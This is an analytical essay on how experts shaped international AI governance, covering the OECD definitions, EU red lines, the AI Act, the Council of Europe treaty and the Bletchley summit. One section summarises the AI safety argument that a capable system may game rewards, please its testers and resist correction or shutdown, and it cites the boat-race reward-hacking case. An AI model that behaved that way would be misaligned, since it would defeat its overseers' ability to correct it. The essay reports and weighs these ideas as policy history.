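By Haas's definition, the group was hardly an epistemic community; it was closer to a drafting committee with well-informed members. A trade union adviser and a Microsoft policy director may both know a lot about AI, but they do not share a theory of what makes it harmful or a test for settling the question. Two subgroups did much of the conceptual work. A Mexican telecoms regulator and a Slovenian AI researcher moderated the subgroup on what AI is, and an American science official and a French computer scientist moderated the one on the life cycle of an AI system, from planning to retirement.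 The OECD published the group's final paper, *Scoping the OECD AI principles*, which covers both subjects.

The committee turned that paper into a draft recommendation and approved it at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. Ministers adopted it on 22 May, about eight months after the experts first met. It contains five principles for everyone involved with AI:

- inclusive growth and well-being
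- respect for human rights and democratic values
- transparency
- robustness and safety
- accountability

Five recommendations to governments then cover matters such as research funding and preparing workers for change. Public Finance Focus' *AI 'must put people first'* (2019) reported that all 36 OECD members signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

A month later, at a summit in Osaka, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed a set of AI principles "drawn from" the Recommendation, as the OECD puts it. The five principles were the same. The G20 supported them but only took note of the recommendations to governments. China, India and Saudi Arabia accepted the expert group's language although they had sent nobody to the group. The language was easier to accept because it was not binding and because few governments would want to speak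 against transparency or well-being.

According to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024), the committee agreed in July 2019 to create a standing network of AI experts "based on the success of this approach", and the network first met in early 2020. A dedicated working party of governments followed in 2022. This is Haas's institutionalisation stage, and it gave the OECD people available to revise the text when the technology changed.

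### Four definitions of an AI system

The definition of an "AI system" needed revising first. The definition matters because a law on AI applies only to what it covers. If a bank's credit-scoring program falls outside the definition, the bank has no duties to its customers under that law, however unfair the scores are.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compared four versions. The OECD wrote the first in 2019 and the second in 2023. The third is in the EU's AI Act of 2024, and the fourth is in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). They differ in these words:

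| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | UN panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | as OECD 2023 | absent |
| Operation | "can … make" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate" | as OECD 2023 | "perceive, learn and act"; "infer from inputs how to generate" |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | adds "content" | as OECD 2023 | adds "actions" |
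| Environments affected | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | as OECD 2023 | absent |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels" | "vary in their levels" | "designed to operate with varying levels" | "varying degrees" |
| Change after release | absent | "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | "adaptiveness" |

The change to "explicit or implicit" objectives widened the definition. In a post explaining the update, the OECD gives the example of ChatGPT, whose objectives nobody programs directly. It acquires them partly by imitating human-written text and partly from people's ratings of its answers. Under the 2019 wording, a developer could have argued that such a system was not AI because no human had defined its objectives.

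"Infers" is meant to separate AI from ordinary software. A payroll program applies formulas that somebody typed in, whereas an image classifier works out its answer by passing the pixels through a trained network. But the OECD and the EU, which both use the verb, draw the line in different places. A later OECD post treats Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an AI system because it used rules supplied by engineers to reason its way to good moves. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act give a similar chess program as an example of software that the Act does not cover.

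Adding "content" confirmed that the definition covers systems that generate text, images or video. The OECD considered this a clarification because content is technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. Replacing "real" with "physical" did not change what the definition covers. The drafters only wanted to avoid implying that virtual environments are unreal.

The OECD's reason for deleting "designed to operate" was similarly modest. Some readers might have thought the phrase described a single system whose autonomy rises and falls. The EU kept the phrase. The new word "adaptiveness" covers products such as recommendation systems, which keep adjusting to their users after release. Under the EU's version, a system "may" adapt, so one that stays fixed once it is on the market still counts.

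The UN panel's wording is looser than the others. The word "actions" shows that the panel means to include AI agents, which carry out tasks such as running code as well as answering questions. But the requirement that a system "learn", taken literally, excludes Deep Blue.

None of the four definitions covers who is responsible for an AI system. The OECD separately defines "AI actors" as those who play an active role in a system's life cycle, including those who deploy or operate it. The AI Act distinguishes "providers", who develop a system, or have one developed, and put it on the market under their own name, from "deployers", who use it in their work. Providers have most of the legal duties.

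### Does the UN wording remove the people who build AI?

Salvaggio objects that the revisions have pushed developers out of the definition. The 2019 version referred to them twice, as the humans who set the objectives and, by implication, as the designers of the system. By 2026 the systems "perceive, learn and act", which gives the impression that nobody made them. Salvaggio also dislikes the panel's statement that AI learns from "experience represented by data", because it likens software to a person and leads readers to wonder what the system might do instead of asking who built it to do that. Salvaggio partly blames the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and regards his warnings about catastrophic risk as free advertising for the industry. Governments everywhere will consult the UN's assessment, so Salvaggio expects the omission to carry over into their policies.

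The wording partly supports this. The UN definition does not mention developers. Shortly afterwards, the panel lists "human cultural traces" such as texts and images among the things that models learn from, so people appear in its account as a source of data but not as engineers.

The explanation is less convincing. The largest deletion, of "human-defined", happened in 2023, before the panel existed, and the OECD had a technical reason for it. According to the OECD post that discusses Deep Blue, a system's objectives and development can always be traced back to a human. The EU then restored "designed", as Salvaggio acknowledges, so the wording has not moved steadily in one direction.

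The rest of the UN report is also blunt about the role of the companies that build AI. It says that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", that companies largely design the safety tests for their own products, and that without independent testing the public depends largely on developers' goodwill. Salvaggio quotes another passage, which calls design and deployment decisions the primary drivers of harm, and finds it at odds with the definition. It is at least as reasonable to read the definition in light of that passage, because the panel was introducing the subject to general readers ("broadly speaking", it says) and its mandate does not allow it to prescribe policy.

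Salvaggio's worry would become serious if a parliament copied the panel's two sentences into a statute without the surrounding pages. This is plausible, since legislators have already borrowed the OECD's definition. But when the EU borrowed it, it wrote its own definitions of who has to comply, as any competent drafter would have to.

### Red lines in Brussels

Salvaggio's concern with who is responsible is typical of the AI ethics community, the researchers and advocates who focus mainly on harms from systems in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and concentrated power. They believe the harm comes from institutions' choices about what data to use, whom to judge with the result, and whether to let those people appeal. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* gives an often-used example: biased algorithms led to false accusations of benefit fraud against thousands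 of people in the Netherlands, Britain and Australia. Testing how capable the software was would not have helped them. The community therefore proposes legal remedies, such as rights to an explanation, duties for whoever deploys a system, and bans on some uses. AI safety researchers, who worry more about what future systems might do, often disagree with the ethics community about priorities.

The ethicists' best early chance to shape a law was the EU's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the Commission set up in June 2018. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that it was to write ethics guidelines first, then recommendations on policy and investment. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that half of the 52 members came from industry: 23 from companies such as Nokia, Google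 and IBM, and three from lobbying associations. The group also included four experts in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights.

One of the ethicists was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. After several workshops, they produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are.

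The group soon dropped the list. According to Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a leaked early draft had a section of red lines, with uses of AI that "should not happen" on EU territory. The group's published draft of December 2018 called them "critical concerns" and said that members had not agreed on how concerning they were. *AI at the service of society* (Metzinger 2019), a set of slides for the European Parliament, reported in March 2019 that no non-negotiable red lines remained and that industry dominated the guidelines. The final text, published on 8 April, says developers should weigh and document tensions between principles.

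Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry members had pushed to delete the term from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association DigitalEurope, had made sure it was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. In an opinion article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud" but also the best text on the subject in the world. He used "ethics washing" to mean that companies keep an ethical debate going to postpone legislation.

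The other side answered only part of the criticism. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Bonefeld-Dahl praised the group's wide range of backgrounds. DataEthics.eu's *A human centric approach to AI*, an account from inside the group, notes that members had considered red lines from the outset and that the guidelines still describe the concerns, if only "in very general terms". Neither addresses Metzinger's complaint that industry members had pushed to have the red lines deleted.

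A better defence is that 52 people who need to agree will usually produce something mild, with or without lobbying. The ethicists themselves blocked one proposal, a section by Metzinger and others on long-term risks, including systems that might become intelligent enough to act independently. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed in, and it shrank to a footnote. Haggstrom (2019) had helped Metzinger with passages that were later cut, and in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* he shares Metzinger's disappointment with the result.

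### What reached the AI Act

The guidelines were voluntary, and the digital rights organisation Access Now urged the Commission to draw the missing red lines itself. In its policy recommendations of June 2019, the expert group advocated rules that get stricter as the risk rises, as Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* reported. The group also called for a ban on scoring individuals on a mass scale, bringing back one of Metzinger's red lines within three months.

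The Commission published a White Paper on AI regulation in February 2020 without any direct input from the group, whose members read about it in the press. Metzinger and his fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh complained about this in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* and concluded that the ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They welcomed the plan to check high-risk products before sale, but they thought that dividing sectors into high-risk and low-risk was too crude and would let harmful products through. The White Paper did not mention autonomous weapons, and it left out the group's proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for each major European university.

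They might have been less gloomy four years later. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, deals with all four of the red lines that Metzinger had described to the reporters:

- It bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated unfavourable treatment, whether a government or a company does it.
- It restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, but allows exceptions such as searching for a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack.
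- It requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.
- It exempts military systems altogether, so autonomous weapons remain legal.

Of the workshops' four proposals, one became a ban close to the original, two became weaker rules and one failed. The Act also prohibits some things not on Metzinger's list, such as software meant to detect employees' emotions at work.

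The group's main positive contribution was a list of seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, technical robustness, good data governance and transparency. The Act's preamble cites the list, and these four became legal duties for providers of high-risk systems. The requirement on social and environmental well-being was mostly left to voluntary codes of conduct. On long-term risks, the Act's provisions on the most capable general-purpose models do mention problems of control. By then ChatGPT had been on the market for more than a year, and legislators no longer regarded such problems as science fiction.

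### UNESCO and the Council of Europe

Two other organisations took up the rights-based view, with opposite results. UNESCO appointed 24 experts in 2020, under the South African philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, to draft a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Government negotiators revised the draft, and all 193 member states adopted it in November 2021. The Recommendation goes further than the EU guidelines, stating that governments and companies should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance and that people should not cede life-and-death decisions to machines. The states that voted for it included China but not the United States, which was not a UNESCO member at the time.

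Because the Recommendation is not binding, governments gave up little by agreeing to it, and they are unlikely to dismantle their cameras because of it. It shows that experts can get almost every government to accept firm language when it commits them to little. UNESCO's drafters also declined to use the OECD's definition, or any fixed one, because they said it would have to change with the technology.

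The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, aimed for a treaty. In May 2019 its foreign ministers agreed to examine whether a legal framework was feasible (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). A committee of government-appointed experts, with civil society observers, spent two years on the question. In December 2021 it suggested that the treaty allow bans on AI uses that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights, and mentioned social scoring and some kinds of biometric identification as candidates.

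From early 2023, a smaller drafting group negotiated the text. It admitted only governments and excluded the observers, reportedly because the United States insisted. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day. It requires the parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, and to give people ways to complain. It bans no uses of AI, but each party must assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban. Parties may choose how to address risks from private companies, and the treaty does not cover national defence. Its definition of an AI system is taken almost word for word from the OECD's 2023 definition.

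### Persuasion or convenience

Convenience is a simpler explanation for the spread of these texts than the influence of the people who drafted them. Officials are short of time and reuse wording that other governments have already accepted. A negotiator who proposes an OECD sentence does not have to defend it, and a company that sells in many countries would rather comply with one definition than with several.

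The history of the definition fits this explanation well. The Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, took the phrase "human-defined objectives" from the OECD's 2019 text and added "content" to the list of outputs. The OECD added the same word in the new definition it adopted on 8 November 2023. It said openly that it wanted this definition to match the rules that the EU and Japan were preparing, and it revised the definition urgently, ahead of a wider review of the Recommendation. On 10 November, IAPP's *OECD updates its definition of artificial intelligence* (2023) relayed a report that the EU would base its own definition on the new wording, and in December the EU's negotiators reached their deal on the Act. None of these steps required anyone to convince a government that AI was dangerous or to change its mind about why.

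Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that companies, experts and campaigners take part in most international AI forums, but states keep control of the agenda, the negotiations and what happens afterwards. In the OECD's expert group, the experts are hard to tell from the states, because 31 members came from national delegations and a vice-minister chaired the group.

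The 2019 drafters chose to define AI by what a system does rather than by listing techniques, and that choice is now in an EU law and an international treaty. The Commission tried listing techniques in an annex in 2021, but legislators dropped it. The drafters clearly influenced the wording, but there is much less evidence that they influenced what governments believe.

The bans are a better test of the experts' influence, because governments had to give something up. Police forces wanted facial recognition, and if officials had only been looking for ready-made text, they could have copied the ethics guidelines, which had no bans. The White Paper of February 2020 proposed none either, but the Commission's draft law did fourteen months later. In between, dozens of civil society organisations and more than a hundred members of the European Parliament had written to the Commission to demand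 red lines, and the law could not pass without the Parliament's consent. Members of the expert group had put social scoring and facial recognition on a list in 2018, but it probably took politicians who could vote on the law to get bans on them into the Act. At the Council of Europe, where the parliamentary assembly could give only an opinion on the treaty, similar proposals became a duty to consider a ban.

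## AI safety researchers and the Bletchley summit

The EU's ethics guidelines of April 2019 mentioned long-term risks from AI only in a footnote. Four and a half years later, at Bletchley Park in England, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable AI systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The reasoning behind this declaration came mostly from the AI safety community, a small network that had done most of its work outside official committees.

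### Why a capable system might resist correction

The community's central causal belief is about loss of control, a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The argument runs roughly as follows:

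1. AI systems keep getting more capable, and nobody has found a reason why they should stop at human ability.
2. Developers cannot write down exactly what they want, so they reward something measurable instead. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding points. The boat circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets and repeatedly catching fire, and never finished the race.
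3. Developers also cannot easily check what a system has learned. A model that shares its makers' aims and a model that has merely learned to please its testers may give the same answers in a test.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and has more money, computers and access. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal therefore has a reason to stop people from correcting it or switching it off, even if it has no ill will towards them.
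5. A system that was capable enough would succeed, and people might not get a second chance.

Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that power is useful for achieving very different goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes the argument built on this idea as one of the two most central arguments for existential risk from AI, along with the argument that AI will soon improve itself at an accelerating pace. The paper challenges recent versions of the power-seeking argument and says governments have taken more interest in it than the reasoning supports. The argument's strength depends largely on how closely a trained model resembles a single-minded planner. Power would help with most goals, but it does not follow that a model trained on human writing will seek power, or seek enough of it to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of the argument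 reply that models resemble such planners more each year because companies are training them to pursue goals through long tasks with little supervision.

In 2023, AI safety researchers had good evidence that AI systems were becoming more capable and that programs exploited badly chosen rewards. They had mainly logic and thought experiments to support the claim that a system would resist correction.

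Members also had a simpler worry, that someone might use a capable model to help make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. This worry requires no theory about what goals an AI system might have, and officials who found the other one far-fetched could accept it. Both lead to similar advice, which is to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities before release and to slow down or stop if the results are bad.

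### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how people come to hold these beliefs in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority) have merged into one epistemic community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their work as an ethnography based on observing forums, forecasting platforms, prize competitions and research papers.

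One account begins with an imaginary computer science student who wants to know whether AI is ethical. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows debates on web forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models, to make them safer. Friends, reading and career advice all encourage the same belief, though nobody orders the student to hold it, and by the end the student's job depends on it too. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) gives real examples. The founder of one new AI policy group had helped to start an effective altruism society at Harvard, and the founder of another had co-directed a project to create such societies at every college.

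Forecasting gives the community a common language. Members estimate when AI will reach some level of ability, or how likely it is to kill everyone, and compare their numbers. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) had already identified this habit as common in the field. Making a forecast requires people to be specific, and they can check predictions about benchmark scores within a few years. Nobody can test a forecast of extinction in the same way, so a precise-looking percentage may rest on little more than the views of people who read the same forums.

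Papers and prizes turn concern about AI risk into work that others can join. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities published in 2016, recast parts of the argument as five engineering problems, including how to supervise systems whose work people cannot fully check. A graduate student could work on these without taking a position on whether AI could cause human extinction. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its forecasts about AI. The exchange went bankrupt two months later and the fund closed.

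Ahmed and colleagues explain well how the community recruits and how its members persuade one another. Their method cannot establish whether members believe the argument because of their friends or because it is good. Most academic disciplines also have favourite textbooks and career advice. The study appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* about AI and power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's editors' view that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" limit what computer scientists can publish. The study is likely to be critical of the community, though members would recognise most of its description.

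The community meets Haas's definition better than the drafting groups at the OECD and in Brussels did. It has shared values, a causal theory and a policy aim, but its standard of evidence is its weak point. As Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* observes, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, escaping some of academia's faults and perhaps losing some of its strengths. They publish much of their work as blog posts and preprints, without peer review. An argument that has survived years of debate on a forum may be sound, but a minister has no way to know whether it is.

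### Meetings, money and posts

Two conferences made AI safety respectable among people who build AI. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which later released the researchers' letter on autonomous weapons, brought academics and company researchers to Puerto Rico, with no journalists present. The participants wrote an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and within days Elon Musk pledged $10 million for such research. Two years later the institute held a larger meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed limits on genetic engineering in 1975. The organisers kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported, which left 23. Several, such as sharing the benefits of AI widely, were too vague to oppose. But one was that catastrophic or existential risks need planning in proportion to their expected impact, and the leaders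 of DeepMind and OpenAI signed it. Neither meeting was aimed mainly at governments, but they meant that when governments later asked the companies whether the danger was real, the people answering had already signed statements acknowledging it.

Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Matsakis reported that by October 2023 Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI. The Future of Life Institute received a donation of more than $600 million, mostly in cryptocurrency, though this was not widely known until 2024. Few academic fields of this size have had donors this large, and the scientists who warned about the ozone layer did not.

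Some of this money put people into government. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy (2022) recommended $2,869,940 for a fellowship that placed specialists in technology policy jobs. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit set up with Open Philanthropy money, took on this kind of work. A 1970 US law lets non-profits pay the salaries of people on loan to public bodies.

Politico reported critically on these arrangements in autumn 2023. Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans* covered Britain, and Brendan Bordelon reported on Washington a month later. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised Bordelon's finding that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators closest to the Senate majority leader on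 AI legislation each had a fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI developers, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now.

Horizon denied having an agenda. It told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows span the ideological spectrum, that their host offices decide what they work on, and that it does not screen applicants for their beliefs (*Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*). The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and a source close to Horizon said that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism. Open Philanthropy later faced a similar attack from David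 Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, who spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders of both parties recognised.

These replies do not fully answer the criticism. Nobody needs to screen applicants for a job that mainly attracts people who already share the worry, and a fellow can influence a senator without instructions from a donor. But the critics only assumed that access to policymakers had led to influence. The strongest claim of an effect on policy came from Jason Matheny, who headed the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the community. At an internal meeting in October 2023, he said that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming White House action on AI. Matheny was in a good position to know, but he also had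 reason to impress the staff.

### Three months in London

British policy provides a clearer test because it changed direction quickly and left written records. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) gives a detailed history. It comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group within the network, so it is more useful here as a source of dates than for its favourable judgements.

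Before 2023, British officials and legislators had heard the argument and mostly set it aside. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2018 that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and that the real risks were "far more mundane". In July 2022 the government told regulators to concentrate on high risks rather than hypothetical ones. Its white paper of March 2023 said it would be "premature" to regulate the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The government also announced £100 million for a taskforce on these models, largely to secure British capabilities and spread the use of AI.

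That same month, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Ian Hogarth, a British technology entrepreneur, were among those who signed it, but no company paused. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

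Those three executives met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in May, discussed the severity of existential risk and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. Sunak announced the summit in June. He also turned the taskforce towards safety and put Hogarth in charge of it. In the UK government's announcement, Hogarth described AI safety as a field that "until now has been under-resourced".

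The sequence resembles the one Haas described. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had shocked officials who did not understand it, and a network that had planned for such a moment was ready with an explanation. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which Dan Hendrycks co-wrote before his Center for AI Safety released the one-sentence statement, advises researchers to "prepare tools and ideas for use in times of crisis".

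The release of ChatGPT alone does not explain the change, because the white paper was published four months later and still called regulation premature. The main difference between March and June was who was speaking. The executives probably mattered more than the researchers, because manufacturers rarely warn about their own products and a prime minister looking for investment would have met with the executives anyway.

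Sunak had his own reasons to listen. He wanted a role for Britain after Brexit, and the Lords committee had already recommended in 2018 that London host a global summit, though on the ethics of AI. He picked advisers who had taken a public position. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) reported an investigation into the taskforce members' private interests and links to effective altruism. Following the advice required little of him because he held back from regulation. A week before the summit, he said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". The network thus decided what the British government discussed but had much less effect on what it required of companies.

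### What the governments signed

The phrase "frontier AI" shows the network's influence on vocabulary. In 2023 Markus Anderljung of GovAI and colleagues proposed rules for "frontier" models, the few that could have dangerous capabilities. Training such models took vast computing power, and the amount used was growing about fourfold a year, so governments could regulate a handful of companies and leave the rest alone. Leading American developers then formed a Frontier Model Forum, and the British government renamed its AI taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

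Sunak also worked on the wording of the summit's declaration. Two weeks before the summit, he was pressing other governments to accept the words "catastrophic harm", according to Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. On 26 October he spoke at the Royal Society. He called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology (Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*), but people remembered the passages about completely losing control of AI to a "superintelligence", possibly leading to extinction. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, suggested the nickname "Dr Doom".

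*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) was milder than the speech. The table compares the network's main claims with the declaration.

| Claim of the AI safety community | Wording of the declaration |
|---|---|
| Capability is growing quickly | "rapid and uncertain rate of change" |
| Goals are hard to specify | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
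| Developers cannot verify what a model has learned | capabilities "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict" |
| People could misuse models to build weapons | special concern about "cybersecurity and biotechnology" |
| The harm could be extreme | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Developers should test for dangerous abilities | "safety testing, through evaluations" |
| A capable system may resist correction | absent |
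| AI could cause human extinction | absent |
| Developers should slow down or pause | absent |

The phrase in the Bletchley Declaration that most clearly shows the influence of AI safety researchers is "alignment with human intent". "Alignment" is their term for making a system pursue the goals its developers want, and neither diplomats nor most computer scientists had used it in this sense ten years earlier. The declaration leaves out the step that makes the researchers' argument frightening, which is that the system resists correction. Governments accepted that control might fail but did not say how or how badly.

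The declaration also includes language from other groups. An earlier paragraph lists fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy, which are the concerns of the AI ethics community, and a later one recommends a "pro-innovation" approach. But the declaration's agenda for further work covers only frontier AI, and the summit's practical results followed that agenda: an international scientific report, government institutes to test models, and more summits. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* presents this as a division of labour, because the UN, the OECD and others were already dealing with wider social questions.

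The agreed text concealed disagreement about the danger. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* identifies the lack of consensus about the challenges as the summit's most important problem, and describes "a very polite but fundamental disagreement" between three camps. Participants came closest to agreeing about biological weapons. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* notes that President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, was broad but unusually specific about biology. It required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences at a lower level of computing power than any others. So governments first wrote detailed rules for the part of the network's case that needed the fewest assumptions about machines' goals.

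### Did the warnings displace other harms?

The AI ethics community thought the summit focused on the wrong risks. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill credited Sunak with attempting leadership but recorded complaints about a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden focus". Roytburg and Miller call the underlying objection the distraction argument: money, talent and attention are limited, so focusing on unlikely disasters takes them away from people whom AI is harming now, and delays justice for those people until the speculative risks are dealt with. Timnit Gebru and three other critics of large language models argued similarly about the pause letter in March 2023, saying that the harms were already happening and resulted from companies' actions rather than from imagined machine minds.

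Many critics add that the warnings benefit the companies. A firm that says its product might end the world also implies that it is immensely powerful, and may hope to help write the rules. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, writes that existential-risk concerns "often eclipsed the long list of material harms" from corporate control of AI and diverted attention from enforcing existing laws.

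Other critics criticise the community's origins. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on an essay in which Gebru and Émile Torres trace AI safety to a group of ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, that they connect with a second wave of eugenics. The paper also objects that developers' safety frameworks come from internal design "rather than democratic deliberation". A minister cannot judge from the community's history whether a model can help someone make a virus, but the objection about democracy is serious whatever one thinks of that history.

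Safety researchers answer that the two agendas compete less than the critics suppose, because independent testing and a duty to report accidents would help with bias as well as loss of control. They also make what Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be right but often give an engineer nothing specific to change. Against the charge that existential risk is a marketing device for avoiding regulation, they can point to companies' opposition to California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. A sister organisation of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. AI Now itself reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a minor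 safety provision within fifteen months.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the distraction argument in experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. Legislators, unlike the public, have to choose between issues because they have limited hours in a session. But the British government had rejected new laws on biased algorithms before it took any interest in extinction, so the summit did not displace any that ministers were about to pass, though it may have drawn attention away from such laws.

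Research on the divide itself finds two groups that mostly ignore each other. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. About 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two. Yet roughly half the authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields, which suggests a large middle ground between the camps. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used an AI model to classify 3,555 papers by how they treated the other side:

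| How papers treat the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| No real engagement | 95.4% of the total |
| Coexistence without discussing the differences | 72 |
| Attempts to connect the two | 59 |
| Direct attacks | 32 |

Ethics papers more often attacked the other school, while safety papers more often coexisted or connected with it. The 95.4% figure is less worrying than it sounds, because a technical paper on, say, detecting errors in medical images has no obvious reason to discuss a rival school. The hostility that journalists describe appears in fewer than 1% of papers.

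The community's funding is a stronger reason to doubt its independence than its ideas are. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Berger defended private funding of safety research, arguing that government moves slowly and that "you don't necessarily want" the companies "regulating themselves". But much of the new money would be shares in those companies. If AI stocks fall, the budget for examining AI companies falls too, and a grant-maker whose donors hold such shares may find some criticism harder to fund. Politicians face a milder version of this problem. By September 2025 Sunak had asked ACOBA, the committee that vets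 former ministers' jobs, about becoming a paid adviser to Anthropic (*Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, 2025). This proves nothing about his motives in 2023, but it made them harder to defend.

### Paris and Delhi

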